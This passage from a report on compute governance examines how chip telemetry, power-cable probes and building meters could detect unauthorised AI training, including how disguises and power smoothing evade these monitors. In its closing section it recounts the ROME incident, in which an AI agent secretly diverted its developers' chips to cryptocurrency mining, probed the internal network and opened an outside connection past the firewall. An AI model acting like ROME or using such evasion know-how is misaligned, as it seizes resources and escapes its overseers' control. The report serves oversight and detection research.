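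### Splitting a run across providers

A developer could also divide one training run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after breaking up bank deposits to keep each one below a reporting limit. A provider can fairly easily add up work spread across its own data centres, but competing providers would have to share customer data to add up work spread among them, which raises commercial, antitrust and privacy law concerns.

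Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a frontier run across providers would be impractical. They assume a threshold slightly above the compute of today's largest models, and a next generation that needs about ten times as much. A developer would then need more than ten providers to keep every part below the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, each part could occupy tens of thousands of H100s for months. Very few companies can supply that many, and finding more than ten of them without attracting attention would be even harder.

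This argument depends on each part being enormous. The large example job is a hundredth of that threshold, so its developer has no reason to split it. Lowering the threshold would create a reason to split and also make splitting easier. If the threshold were 10^23 FLOP, the large job would divide into about ten parts the size of the middle job, each needing a few hundred chips for a week or two. Many specialist firms rent clusters of that size, so a shortage of suitable providers would no longer make the threshold hard to evade. The developer would still lose some time and efficiency coordinating the parts. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that these losses are shrinking, because newer training methods need much less communication between clusters.

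*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers pool their records. Each provider would check a job's total computation, its speed, and the capacity of the network between servers. It would classify a job as training if all three exceed their thresholds, and as potential training if any one does. Providers would report these jobs to a central body under coded customer identifiers. The central body would add up the jobs that could belong together and identify customers whose combined computation or speed is high enough for a frontier run.

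Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first cutoff for total computation at about 10^24 operations when the reporting threshold is 10^26, so that the parts of a larger run can be added up. They calculate a job's total from the hardware's theoretical capacity, so the large job would count as about 2.4×10^24 operations and exceed the cutoff, while the middle job would count as 2.4×10^23 and fall below it. Even the small job could count as potential training if it ran on tightly networked servers, but so could almost any other job on the same kind of cluster.

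Most of these flags would lead to no inspection, because the central body looks for frontier runs. It would act on a customer's computing speed if the customer could reach 10^26 operations within three to four years, which takes about 800 to 1,070 H100s at peak speed. The large job's 1,024 chips fall inside that range, so whether anyone inspected it would depend on where the central body set the threshold. The middle job, on 256 chips, would not be inspected.

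Seferis and Fist argue for their scheme but do not test it on real jobs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them identify their customers reliably and share reports, and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They accept extra false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training that unnecessary inspections would be a small burden. At mid scale there are many more providers and customers, and a student run can finish in days or weeks, possibly before anyone has combined the reports.

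The scheme also requires every provider to distinguish training from other work. Seferis and Fist expect rough sorting to be enough for very large jobs, but they note that the public datasets researchers have used to develop classifiers do not represent frontier training.

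## Recognising training from chip and power readings

Training and inference can produce identical bills, but they use chips differently. Three studies from 2026 tried to use that difference to recognise training, with readings from the chips' built-in sensors, a probe on one chip's power cable and a meter on a whole building's supply. The first two methods could work on a job of any size if someone can collect trustworthy readings from the machines involved. The building meter does not require trusting the operator's machines, but it has worked only in simulation, and only for a run that makes up a large share of the building's load.

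### Why training leaves a physical trace

In each round of training, called an iteration, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight should change (the backward pass) and then update the weights.

Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because inference needs only a forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that no disguise can remove this extra work, because a model does not learn without it. However, a monitor does not know how much text a job has processed, so it cannot check for the threefold difference directly and has to look at how the readings change over time.

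During each weight update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

Jobs that run on many chips have a second, larger rhythm. The chips each process part of the batch, then exchange results and wait for the slowest before continuing. Power draw is high while they compute and falls while they communicate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's draw at up to 700 watts when working and about 100 when idle, with iterations lasting from one to ten seconds. Since the chips keep in step, their swings add up. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that every few seconds, large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second.

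Inference usually has no comparable shared rhythm, because users send requests at different times and the serving software keeps adding and removing them.

The length of an iteration depends on the batch size and the number of chips. A plausible batch size for pre-training is 4 million tokens per weight update. At that size, each iteration of the large and middle example jobs takes about 1.9 seconds on the schedules used earlier. The small job has fewer chips, and with 1 million tokens per update, its iterations take about 7.6 seconds.

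Training a student model takes the same computation whether people or another model wrote its training text, so these methods can detect training but can't tell whether it is distillation. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning are harder to recognise as training because the student spends much of its time between updates generating text, which is inference. Neither of the two studies that measured real chips lists either kind of training among the workloads it tested.

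### Nine readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. They collected each reading once a second, which does not measurably slow the job. An earlier method based on a detailed profiling tool made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine readings do not expose the customer's weights, data or code.

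The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and no run used more than eight chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the researchers disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

Their workload classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that vote on each case. From a short stretch of readings, it calculates 166 statistics, such as how much the power varies and whether it repeats at regular intervals. It first classifies the job as AI or not, then classifies AI jobs as training or inference. The second step excludes absolute levels of power and memory, which would otherwise tie it to particular chips and models.

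A classifier needs these patterns over time because a snapshot can be misleading. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 had a ratio of computation to memory traffic within the range for training. The ratio for some language models processing a prompt was almost the same as for training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on 30-second stretches of readings. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. Its accuracy was nearly the same on five-second stretches. On undisguised runs alone, it made no errors if it had learned from the same chip model, and was more than 99% accurate if it had not. This suggests that disguised runs caused many of the errors.

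Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. In the results below, a disguise is "new" if the classifier had seen other disguises but not that one.

| Disguised training runs | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Any disguise the classifier had already learned | 100% |
| New disguises, several chips | 99.6–100% |
| New disguises, one chip, average over 14 kinds | 93.8% |
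| New disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings | 43–87% |

The classifier scored below 90% on five of the 20 kinds of disguise when they were new to it. Its lowest score, 43%, was in what Rahman and Tajdari consider a disaster scenario, where a developer has obtained the regulator's classifier and designed the job to evade it. A provider would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and retrain it regularly.

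The results for several chips are the most relevant to the example jobs, since even the small job uses 64 chips. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, so student models with 8 or 32 billion are within the range they tested. But they ran all their experiments on a single server, while the small job needs eight servers and the large job 128. Chips in different servers communicate over a different kind of network than chips in the same server. They think training will remain distinctive across servers because it requires so much communication, but they have not tested this.

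The tests also did not include a system serving many users at once, which is a common use of rented chips. Such a system's readings might be easier or harder to tell from training than those of the simpler inference jobs in the dataset. Until someone measures this, a provider cannot assume that the 3.06% false-alarm rate would apply to its own customers. The practical burden of false alarms also depends on how many legitimate jobs the provider checks.

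### Who controls the readings

All these detection rates apply only if the readings are genuine. The chip's sensors report through software, and anyone with enough control over that software could make it return false values, which would lead even a perfect classifier to the wrong answer. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the readings are protected against this.

Whether chip and power readings can be trusted depends on who is monitoring whom. A cloud provider may be able to collect readings that a virtual-machine customer cannot alter, but this is harder with a bare-metal customer. A developer that owns its chips controls all the software, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's honesty, as with a compliance report.

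Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would remove this dependence. The monitor must read the values from a source that the operator cannot alter, the hardware must sign them with a built-in key before they leave the machine, and the machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the protected readings and monitoring software needed for this do not yet exist.

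An independent electricity meter offers a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari put one on a desktop computer and ran 49 workloads. For ordinary jobs, power at the wall rose almost watt for watt with the power the chip reported, so the sensors are accurate when nobody interferes. Some disguised runs drew 180 to 230 watts more at the wall than the chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The extra power went to the computer's main processor, which the chip's sensors do not cover.

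### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 instead of the chip's own sensors. They recorded the probe's signal 10 million times a second. An auditor could own such a probe, so the chip's operator would have no software to tamper with.

A set of 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three ordinary kinds of training, as well as 24 non-AI workloads and an idle chip. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been 55% accurate.

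The weight update was the clearest sign of training. It is quieter than the forward and backward passes and leaves a distinct pattern at low frequencies. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. Cheaper, slower equipment might therefore be enough to recognise training.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training runs under four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of runs for three of the kinds, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that looks specifically for the dip from a weight update raised this to at least 98%, but also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to tune the rule.

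The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a disguised job would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such costs make concealment uneconomic at frontier scale. The costs are a much weaker deterrent at mid scale. At $3.39 per chip-hour, the small job's bill would rise from $4,600 to at most about $15,000, and the large job's from $2.3 million to between $3.2 million and $7.5 million.

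Wider use of the probe faces practical obstacles. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, which had no other chips to communicate with. It was on a plug-in card with its own power cable. Chips in large training servers usually sit on a shared board, so a probe would need to attach somewhere else. An auditor would need physical access to the servers and probably a continuing presence on site.

The recordings were also easier to classify than some real ones would be, because the researchers chose settings that put at least one complete weight update in every five-second training trace. By the estimate above, the small job would update its weights only every 7.6 seconds, so a monitor would have to record for longer to be sure of including an update. The inference recordings covered models processing prompts but not generating answers, although generation takes up much of a chatbot's time.

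### The rhythm in a building's power

A regulator is more likely to get permission for one meter on a building's supply than for a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed a method for recognising training from such a meter's readings. They tested it on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

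Kimpson and colleagues simulated the training load using a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of how AI data centres affect the electricity grid. In the simulation, a training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and its power draw falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model of inference, based on how serving software works, but have not checked it against real measurements.

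The main difficulty is that a training run's iterations do not all take the same time. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow every iteration for minutes or hours. A detector that looks for a fixed frequency loses the signal as the frequency drifts. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracking method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint signal as its frequency changes.

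The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

contrast = ln(strength at the chosen frequency ÷ median strength across the band)

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − total frequency steps jumped) ÷ number of frames

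A steady or slowly drifting rhythm gives a high score, because one path can follow it from frame to frame. Random fluctuations give a low score, because the path keeps jumping between frequencies and loses a point for each jump. The program raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of five-minute windows without the main training run would trigger an alarm.

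At that false-alarm rate, the program detected every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% at the largest drift tested. A fixed-frequency detector did nearly as well when the rhythm was perfectly steady, detecting 98% of runs, but it detected 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight kinds of concealment at various strengths. The program still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. In follow-up tests, the most effective disguise reduced detection to 27% of five-minute windows. When the researchers combined a full day of results, they caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

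A detected rhythm can come from something other than training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with similar cycles, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's own power controller. Their detectors labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the irregular inference in the simulation, and a real site with more regular work could have a higher rate.

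The method also needs a faster meter than data centres usually have. It works with at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the power readings Meta collects from the racks in one of its AI data centres. The power supplies average each reading over one second, and the system logs one every few seconds. In the simulation, averaging over one second was enough to cut detection to 32%. Meta's existing records would probably be unsuitable, so a regulator would have to install its own meter.

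The small job's rhythm might also be too slow for the program to detect. One iteration every 7.6 seconds is about 0.13 cycles per second, less than half the lowest frequency the program searches. Kimpson and colleagues note that a regulator could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

### When the job is a small part of the load

A much bigger obstacle for mid-scale runs is their small share of the metered power. In the main simulation, one training run accounts for 90% of the peak AI load. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs account for the rest, at about 1.25% each.

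The eight small jobs are background, present with or without the main run, and the researchers set the alarm threshold with them included. The program is therefore meant to raise no alarm at a site running only four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. This makes sense for a regulator looking for a frontier run, but not for one looking for a student model, whose training would be among the small jobs treated as background.

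The large example job would use about as small a share of a 100-megawatt site's capacity as one of those background jobs. Figures from Ardestani and colleagues imply 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of servers, networks and supporting equipment. On 1,024 chips, the large job would draw about 1.4 megawatts, or 1.4% of capacity.

The largest sites are about ten times bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts in November, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. The next table compares the example jobs with New Carlisle and with smaller parts of a power system. The switchboard and panel sizes are from Meta's data centre, where each main switchboard can supply about 3 megawatts and each panel feeding the racks 197.5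 kilowatts.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Approximate power | 0.09 MW | 0.36 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Share of New Carlisle | 0.009% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Share of a 100 MW site | 0.09% | 0.36% | 1.4% |
| Share of one main switchboard | 3% | 12% | 47% |
| Share of one rack-level panel | 45% | Fills about 2 panels | Fills about 7 panels |

The lowest share Kimpson and colleagues tested for the main run was 20%, and the program still detected the run every time. The large job would reach that share only at a site of about 7 megawatts or less, the middle job at about 1.8 megawatts or less, and the small job at about 0.4 megawatts or less.

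Nobody has published detection rates for jobs with between 1% and 20% of the load, so the point at which the method stops working is unknown. The signal weakens quickly as a job's share shrinks. A job with 1.25% of the load has power swings 72 times smaller than a similar job with 90%, and because the program measures the square of the swing, its signal is about 5,000 times weaker. Real inference might fluctuate less than the simulated kind, since the fluctuations of many separate services would partly cancel out. That would make small jobs easier to detect, but other small training jobs would still produce their own rhythms.

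Meters closer to the chips would improve the odds of recognising a training job. If all the large job's chips were on one main switchboard, the job would account for nearly half of the switchboard's load, well within the range that worked in simulation. The small job could stand out on a single rack-level panel. But Meta's 150-megawatt site has 60 main switchboards and would need at least 760 panels to supply its full load. A provider could also spread a job's chips across several switchboards or panels for ordinary scheduling reasons.

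Whole-site meters would work best for mid-scale jobs at small data centres, but those are the sites that outsiders are least likely to know about. Epoch AI mainly tracks sites planned to reach at least 100 megawatts and says that smaller ones are harder to find.

Electricity companies also have reason to watch for power swings, but much larger ones. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a site's rhythmic swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* estimates a swing of 249 watts per H100, so about 40,000 chips would have to work in step to reach this limit. The large job would reach about 2.5% of it.

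Data-centre operators are also removing the swings in power draw to protect the grid and their own equipment. Meta tested software that evens out the chips' power use. On a cluster occupying the whole site, it eliminated the pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that store energy when demand is low and release it when demand is high. In Nvidia's tests, they removed most of the variation in the power a rack drew from the grid. At sites with such equipment, a building meter might detect little rhythm even from a frontier run. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the energy store and the chips, but with a store inside the rack, like Nvidia's, the meter must be there too.

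A regulator could ignore the rhythm of the power readings and check whether a site used more energy in total than its declared work required. This is a weak test, because the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter can read. From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case power readings could not rule out hidden work larger than a machine's entire declared capacity. Under the most favourable restrictions on the operator, the amount they could not rule out fell to 5.9% of capacity. If that held for a 100-megawatt site, which could run about 72,000 H100s, the work of about 4,200 chips could go undetected, enough for four large jobs at once.

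### What providers use today

No cloud provider appears to have said publicly that it uses any of these three methods to look for training runs. Providers and chip owners collect some of the same readings, but for other purposes. Meta's system measures power every second to avoid overloading equipment, and lowers the chips' power when a switchboard or panel nears its limit. It uses the job scheduler's list to select which jobs to slow down, so it doesn't need to infer from the power readings what the chips are doing.

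Nvidia sells the closest thing to a ready-made monitoring system, a service called Fleet Intelligence that collects readings from data-centre chips and checks their health and integrity. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre operators and made it generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's launch description covers inventory, alerts and cryptographic integrity checks, but not recognising training. The service could supply much of the data that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs. However, it relies on a program running on the operator's own servers, so a regulator would still need proof that nobody had altered the readings.

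Cloud providers may know even less about their customers' work. *Workload Intelligence* (2025), a paper on sharing more information between cloud platforms and the programs they run, calls workloads "largely opaque to the cloud platform". The provider typically knows only what type of virtual machine the customer rented and perhaps a label, such as whether the provider may interrupt the machine. Some evidence suggests that better readings would help at this scale. Rahman and Tajdari cite energy-planning measurements from Microsoft's cloud that show systematic differences in power use between training and inference.

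The research still lacks a trial on a working cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulated data with measurements from many chips and an external meter, but do not yet have the hardware. Outside researchers cannot easily provide this evidence because companies keep most facility-level power data private.

To settle the question for mid-scale runs, a provider would have to run training jobs of known size alongside its customers' ordinary work, with its usual power smoothing on and meters at the rack, switchboard and building. The jobs would need to range from most of the metered load down to 1% or less, and include student models that alternate between writing text and learning from it. Chip readings from the same trial would show whether Rahman and Tajdari's detection and false-alarm rates hold across more than one server.

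## Telling an unauthorised job from ordinary ones

Even a classifier that identified training runs perfectly would flag many of a provider's customers, because training models is one of the main reasons people rent AI chips. Power draw and billed hours are the same whether or not the person who started the run had permission.

"Unauthorised" can mean several things, and different people hold the evidence for each. When an AI agent or an intruder starts a job in a company's account, only the company can establish that no employee asked for it. When a customer needed an export licence and had none, the evidence is in the customer's ownership records. When the training text came from another developer's model in breach of that developer's terms, the developer may have noticed the requests, but the cloud provider would not have seen them. Anyone searching chip readings or bills has to distinguish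 the job from all the legitimate runs of the same size.

### How many runs are the same size

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A separate Epoch AI list from mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. That leaves about 290 known models between the two EU thresholds. The large example job falls within this range, and the middle one is at its lower edge.

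These totals cover all years, so they do not show how many runs are under way at once, but comparing them with an earlier count gives a rough estimate. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP in spring 2024, and another 86 that might have been. Over the next fourteen months the total grew by 157 to 243 models, or 11 to 17 a month, depending on how many of the 86 are included in the 2024 count. Some of that growth probably came from better searching. If each run took 27 days, as the large job does, 10 to 15 would have been running on a typical day.

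The true number was certainly higher. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything built on it as one entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built on V3, appear once. A developer who used the large job to retrain an existing model might therefore add nothing to the count. The count also omits failed runs and models that companies keep secret. The sizes are approximate. Epoch AI rates its best-documented compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and others to within 10 or 30, so a model listed at 10^24 FLOP could be closer in size to the middle job than the large one.

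Nobody publishes a comparable count for the small job. Rahman, Owen and You found hundreds of models above 10^22 FLOP by 2024, but the small job uses a fifth of that compute. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, counts 944 models of all sizes published in 2024. Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights, passed a million models that year, many of them adapted from other developers' models. Most of the million took far less compute than the small job, but the gap between the two counts gives some idea of how much fine-tuning the research databases miss.

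A provider can get a more useful figure from its own capacity. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, which supply 876 million chip-hours a year, and 1% of that time goes to legitimate training jobs of a given size. The next table shows how many such jobs it would host in a year.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours per job | 1,350 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| Jobs a year | 6,500 | 130 | 13 |
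| Roughly | 18 a day | 2 or 3 a week | 1 a month |

The 1% is an assumption, but it does not affect the ratio between the columns. One employee could phone every customer who ran a job like the large one and ask what it was for, while doing this for jobs like the small one would take a whole department of employees.

Larger runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI's median projection is for about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Knowing every developer personally may become impractical even at the states' reporting threshold.

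### What a classifier's flag is worth

Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, including 2,000 legitimate training jobs and one unauthorised training job. Its classifier has the detection rate (98.9%) and false alarm rate (3.06%) that Rahman and Tajdari measured for chip readings.

| | Jobs | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised training | 1 | 1 (with 98.9% probability) |
| Legitimate training | 2,000 | 1,978 |
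| Everything else | 7,999 | 245 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 2,220 |

Of the jobs the classifier flags, 89% are training, but the chance that any one of them is the unauthorised job is about 1 in 2,250. Checking them all at an hour each would take one person more than a year.

Improving the classifier would hardly shorten the list. A perfect classifier would remove the 245 false alarms but still flag 2,001 jobs, because it would correctly identify every legitimate training run as training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can also raise the confidence level at which the classifier flags a job, and would probably want to, to avoid troubling honest customers. This would also remove false alarms first. Raising the level far enough to remove legitimate training runs would make the classifier worse at recognising training, and it might then miss the unauthorised run too.

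The example is only illustrative, because Rahman and Tajdari measured those rates on 30-second stretches of readings, not whole jobs. A job that lasts a day contains 2,880 stretches. If one flagged stretch were enough to flag the job, a day of ordinary inference would produce about 88 false alarms at the 3.06% rate, and nearly every customer would end up on the list. If the provider required most of the stretches to look like training, random errors would almost cancel out, and the false-alarm rate for whole jobs could fall far below 3%. However, stretches from the same job resemble one another, so if the classifier gets one wrong, it may well get the others wrong too. The rate for whole jobs therefore depends on the provider's rule and its customers' workloads, and the provider would have to measure how the rule performs on those workloads.

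### Signs that could narrow the list

Identifying an unauthorised job depends mostly on other evidence, some of which is already available to the provider or the account holder. Every sign in the next table also has innocent causes.

| Sign | Who could notice it | Ordinary jobs that show it too |
|---|---|---|
| A new customer places a large order | The provider's sales staff | A start-up that has just raised money |
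| Actual use differs from declared use | The provider, from usage records or a classifier | A chatbot company that retrains its model at night |
| Payment is late, or comes from an unexpected source | The provider's billing staff, or a bank | A parent company or reseller paying for someone else |
| Machines exchange data with unfamiliar addresses | The account holder's security team, sometimes the provider | Software updates and downloads of new training data |
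| No employee requested the job | The account holder | Automatic retraining, or poor record keeping |

How much a sign helps depends on how much more often it occurs with unauthorised jobs than with legitimate ones:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of unauthorised jobs that show it ÷ share of legitimate jobs that show it)

A flagged job in the example starts with odds of about 1 to 2,250 of being unauthorised. If, to use invented frequencies, half of unauthorised jobs and 1% of legitimate ones come from new customers with large orders, this sign raises the odds fiftyfold, to 1 to 45. A second sign, ten times as common among unauthorised jobs as among legitimate ones, would raise them to 1 to 4.5, or a little under one chance in five, which would be enough to justify a telephone call. Nobody appears to have published real frequencies, and nobody could measure them well with so few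 known cases. Multiplying also exaggerates the effect when signs tend to occur together, as a new customer and an unusual payment probably do.

A classifier could help most by comparing actual use with declared use. If all 2,000 legitimate customers in the example had declared that they were training models, the provider could set them aside. That would leave the 245 false alarms, plus the unauthorised job if the customer running it had declared something else. A better classifier would then be valuable, because cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.3% would shorten the list to about 25. However, this method finds only customers who misstate their work. A company that truthfully says it is fine-tuning a language model drops off the list even if it has no right to the data or lacks a licence it needed for the chips.

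Most of these signs disappear when the job runs inside a legitimate account. There is no new customer or unusual payment, and the developer may never have had to declare a use for each job. The remaining signs are network traffic and who requested the work. The developer can check its scheduler's log for jobs that match no project, but this works poorly for the small job, because researchers start runs of that size on their own initiative and an agent may start them on a researcher's behalf. The log would then show an employee's name beside a job the employee had never heard of, or had requested only indirectly, by asking the agent to improve a result.

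### Mining on other people's machines

The best-documented unauthorised use of cloud computing is cryptocurrency mining, which turns stolen chip time directly into money. In its *Threat Horizons* report of November 2021, Google examined 50 recently compromised machines belonging to its cloud customers and found that intruders had used 86% of them for mining. In 58% of the cases where Google could reconstruct the timing, the intruders downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. No employee can respond that quickly, so the owner usually learns of the mining afterwards, from a security alert or an unexpected bill.

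A US fraud case from the same year involved about as much money as the large example job. A Nebraska man, who pleaded guilty in 2024, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers and did not pay for it. According to the Justice Department, he ran accounts under several personal and company names from January to August 2021. The providers asked him about odd usage and growing unpaid balances, but he put them off. The warning signs did alert the providers, but over a period of months, whereas the large job would finish in four weeks and the small one in a day.

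Cryptocurrency mining is also easier to recognise as unauthorised than training is. A company that rents chips for AI has no reason to mine on them, so a provider or security team that detects mining has found an unauthorised job. Training is an expected use of those chips, so detecting it would not by itself reveal a problem.

This is partly why the ROME agent's developers found out that it had diverted their chips to cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* describes an urgent meeting early one morning after the cloud firewall raised several severe alerts at once. Some were for attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and others were for traffic typical of mining. ROME had also opened a connection to an outside machine, which could have let that machine back in past the firewall.

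The developers note that the first warning came from security monitoring, not from their training curves, the charts that show how well a model is learning. They were watching those charts closely, but the loss of computing power had not led them to investigate. The diversion also raised their operating costs, so it might eventually have shown up in the accounts. *Let It Flow* does not give the time between the first diversion and the explanation. The technical report dates from December 2025, and general readers learned of the case later through news coverage such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), which appeared in March.

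### Megaspeed and restricted customers

The Megaspeed case involves far more chips than any example job, and the missing permission is of a different kind. The Singapore company, which US officials suspect of helping to move restricted Nvidia technology to China, was a new customer with very large orders. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation in 2023 and that the company later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

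Suspicious activity in 2024 prompted the American investigation of Megaspeed, according to News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026). According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in person. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that local law enforcement took part in the visit. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in November 2026, about two years after the inquiry began.

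*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $787 million would buy nearly 16,000 chips, about 15 times as many as the large job uses.

Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its December 2025 statement, which says that six months of inspections and reviews by the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also said that the claims of diversion were debunked. Counting the chips in a data centre can confirm that nobody has shipped them to China, but even a thorough count does not reveal who is using them from abroad.

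Financial records have revealed more about the customers. Reuters reviewed internal documents covering about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, including contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the documents. Its dealings with Megaspeed included billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) says the hardware is subject to US export controls on China.

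Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, had already traced part of this link through the two companies' subsidiaries without internal documents. Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, and its Singapore office showed no sign of activity when journalists visited in October 2025. A provider could use the same kinds of evidence to trace a customer's owners, but it would need a reason to look that hard.

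Some of this computing may have been legal when Megaspeed agreed to supply it, because US law did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. Similar arrangements could need a licence under the export rule of November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes that rule as the first policy response to the affair. Readings from the chips would be identical before and after the rule took effect. The published records also do not establish what anyone trained. US agencies accuse Alibaba, among other companies, of distilling American models, but nothing made public so far shows that a student model was trained on Megaspeed's machines.

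### The cases that nobody has found

None of these incidents was an unauthorised training run. The closest known case is still MiniMax's training of a student model, which was under way when Anthropic detected the company's requests to Claude, but Anthropic complained about the data, not about who was using the chips. In the other cases, the evidence came from firewalls, unpaid bills, sales records and company documents, and a workload classifier does not appear to have exposed any of them.

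The record is also biased towards activity that is easy to notice. Mining earns money only while it continues, so the account holder has time to see a bill, and it usually has to communicate with outside machines. A hardware trade worth billions of dollars leaves invoices, customs entries and employees who can talk. The small example job lasts a day and costs less than $10,000. ROME's developers found the cause of their alerts only after several recurrences, and a one-day run might not recur at all.

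The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. If each unauthorised run had a 5% chance of being discovered, ten runs would have a 60% chance of all going unnoticed. Companies may also keep quiet about the runs they discover. The public knows about ROME because its developers chose to describe the incident in a technical report, and a company worried about its customers or its share price might not have disclosed it.

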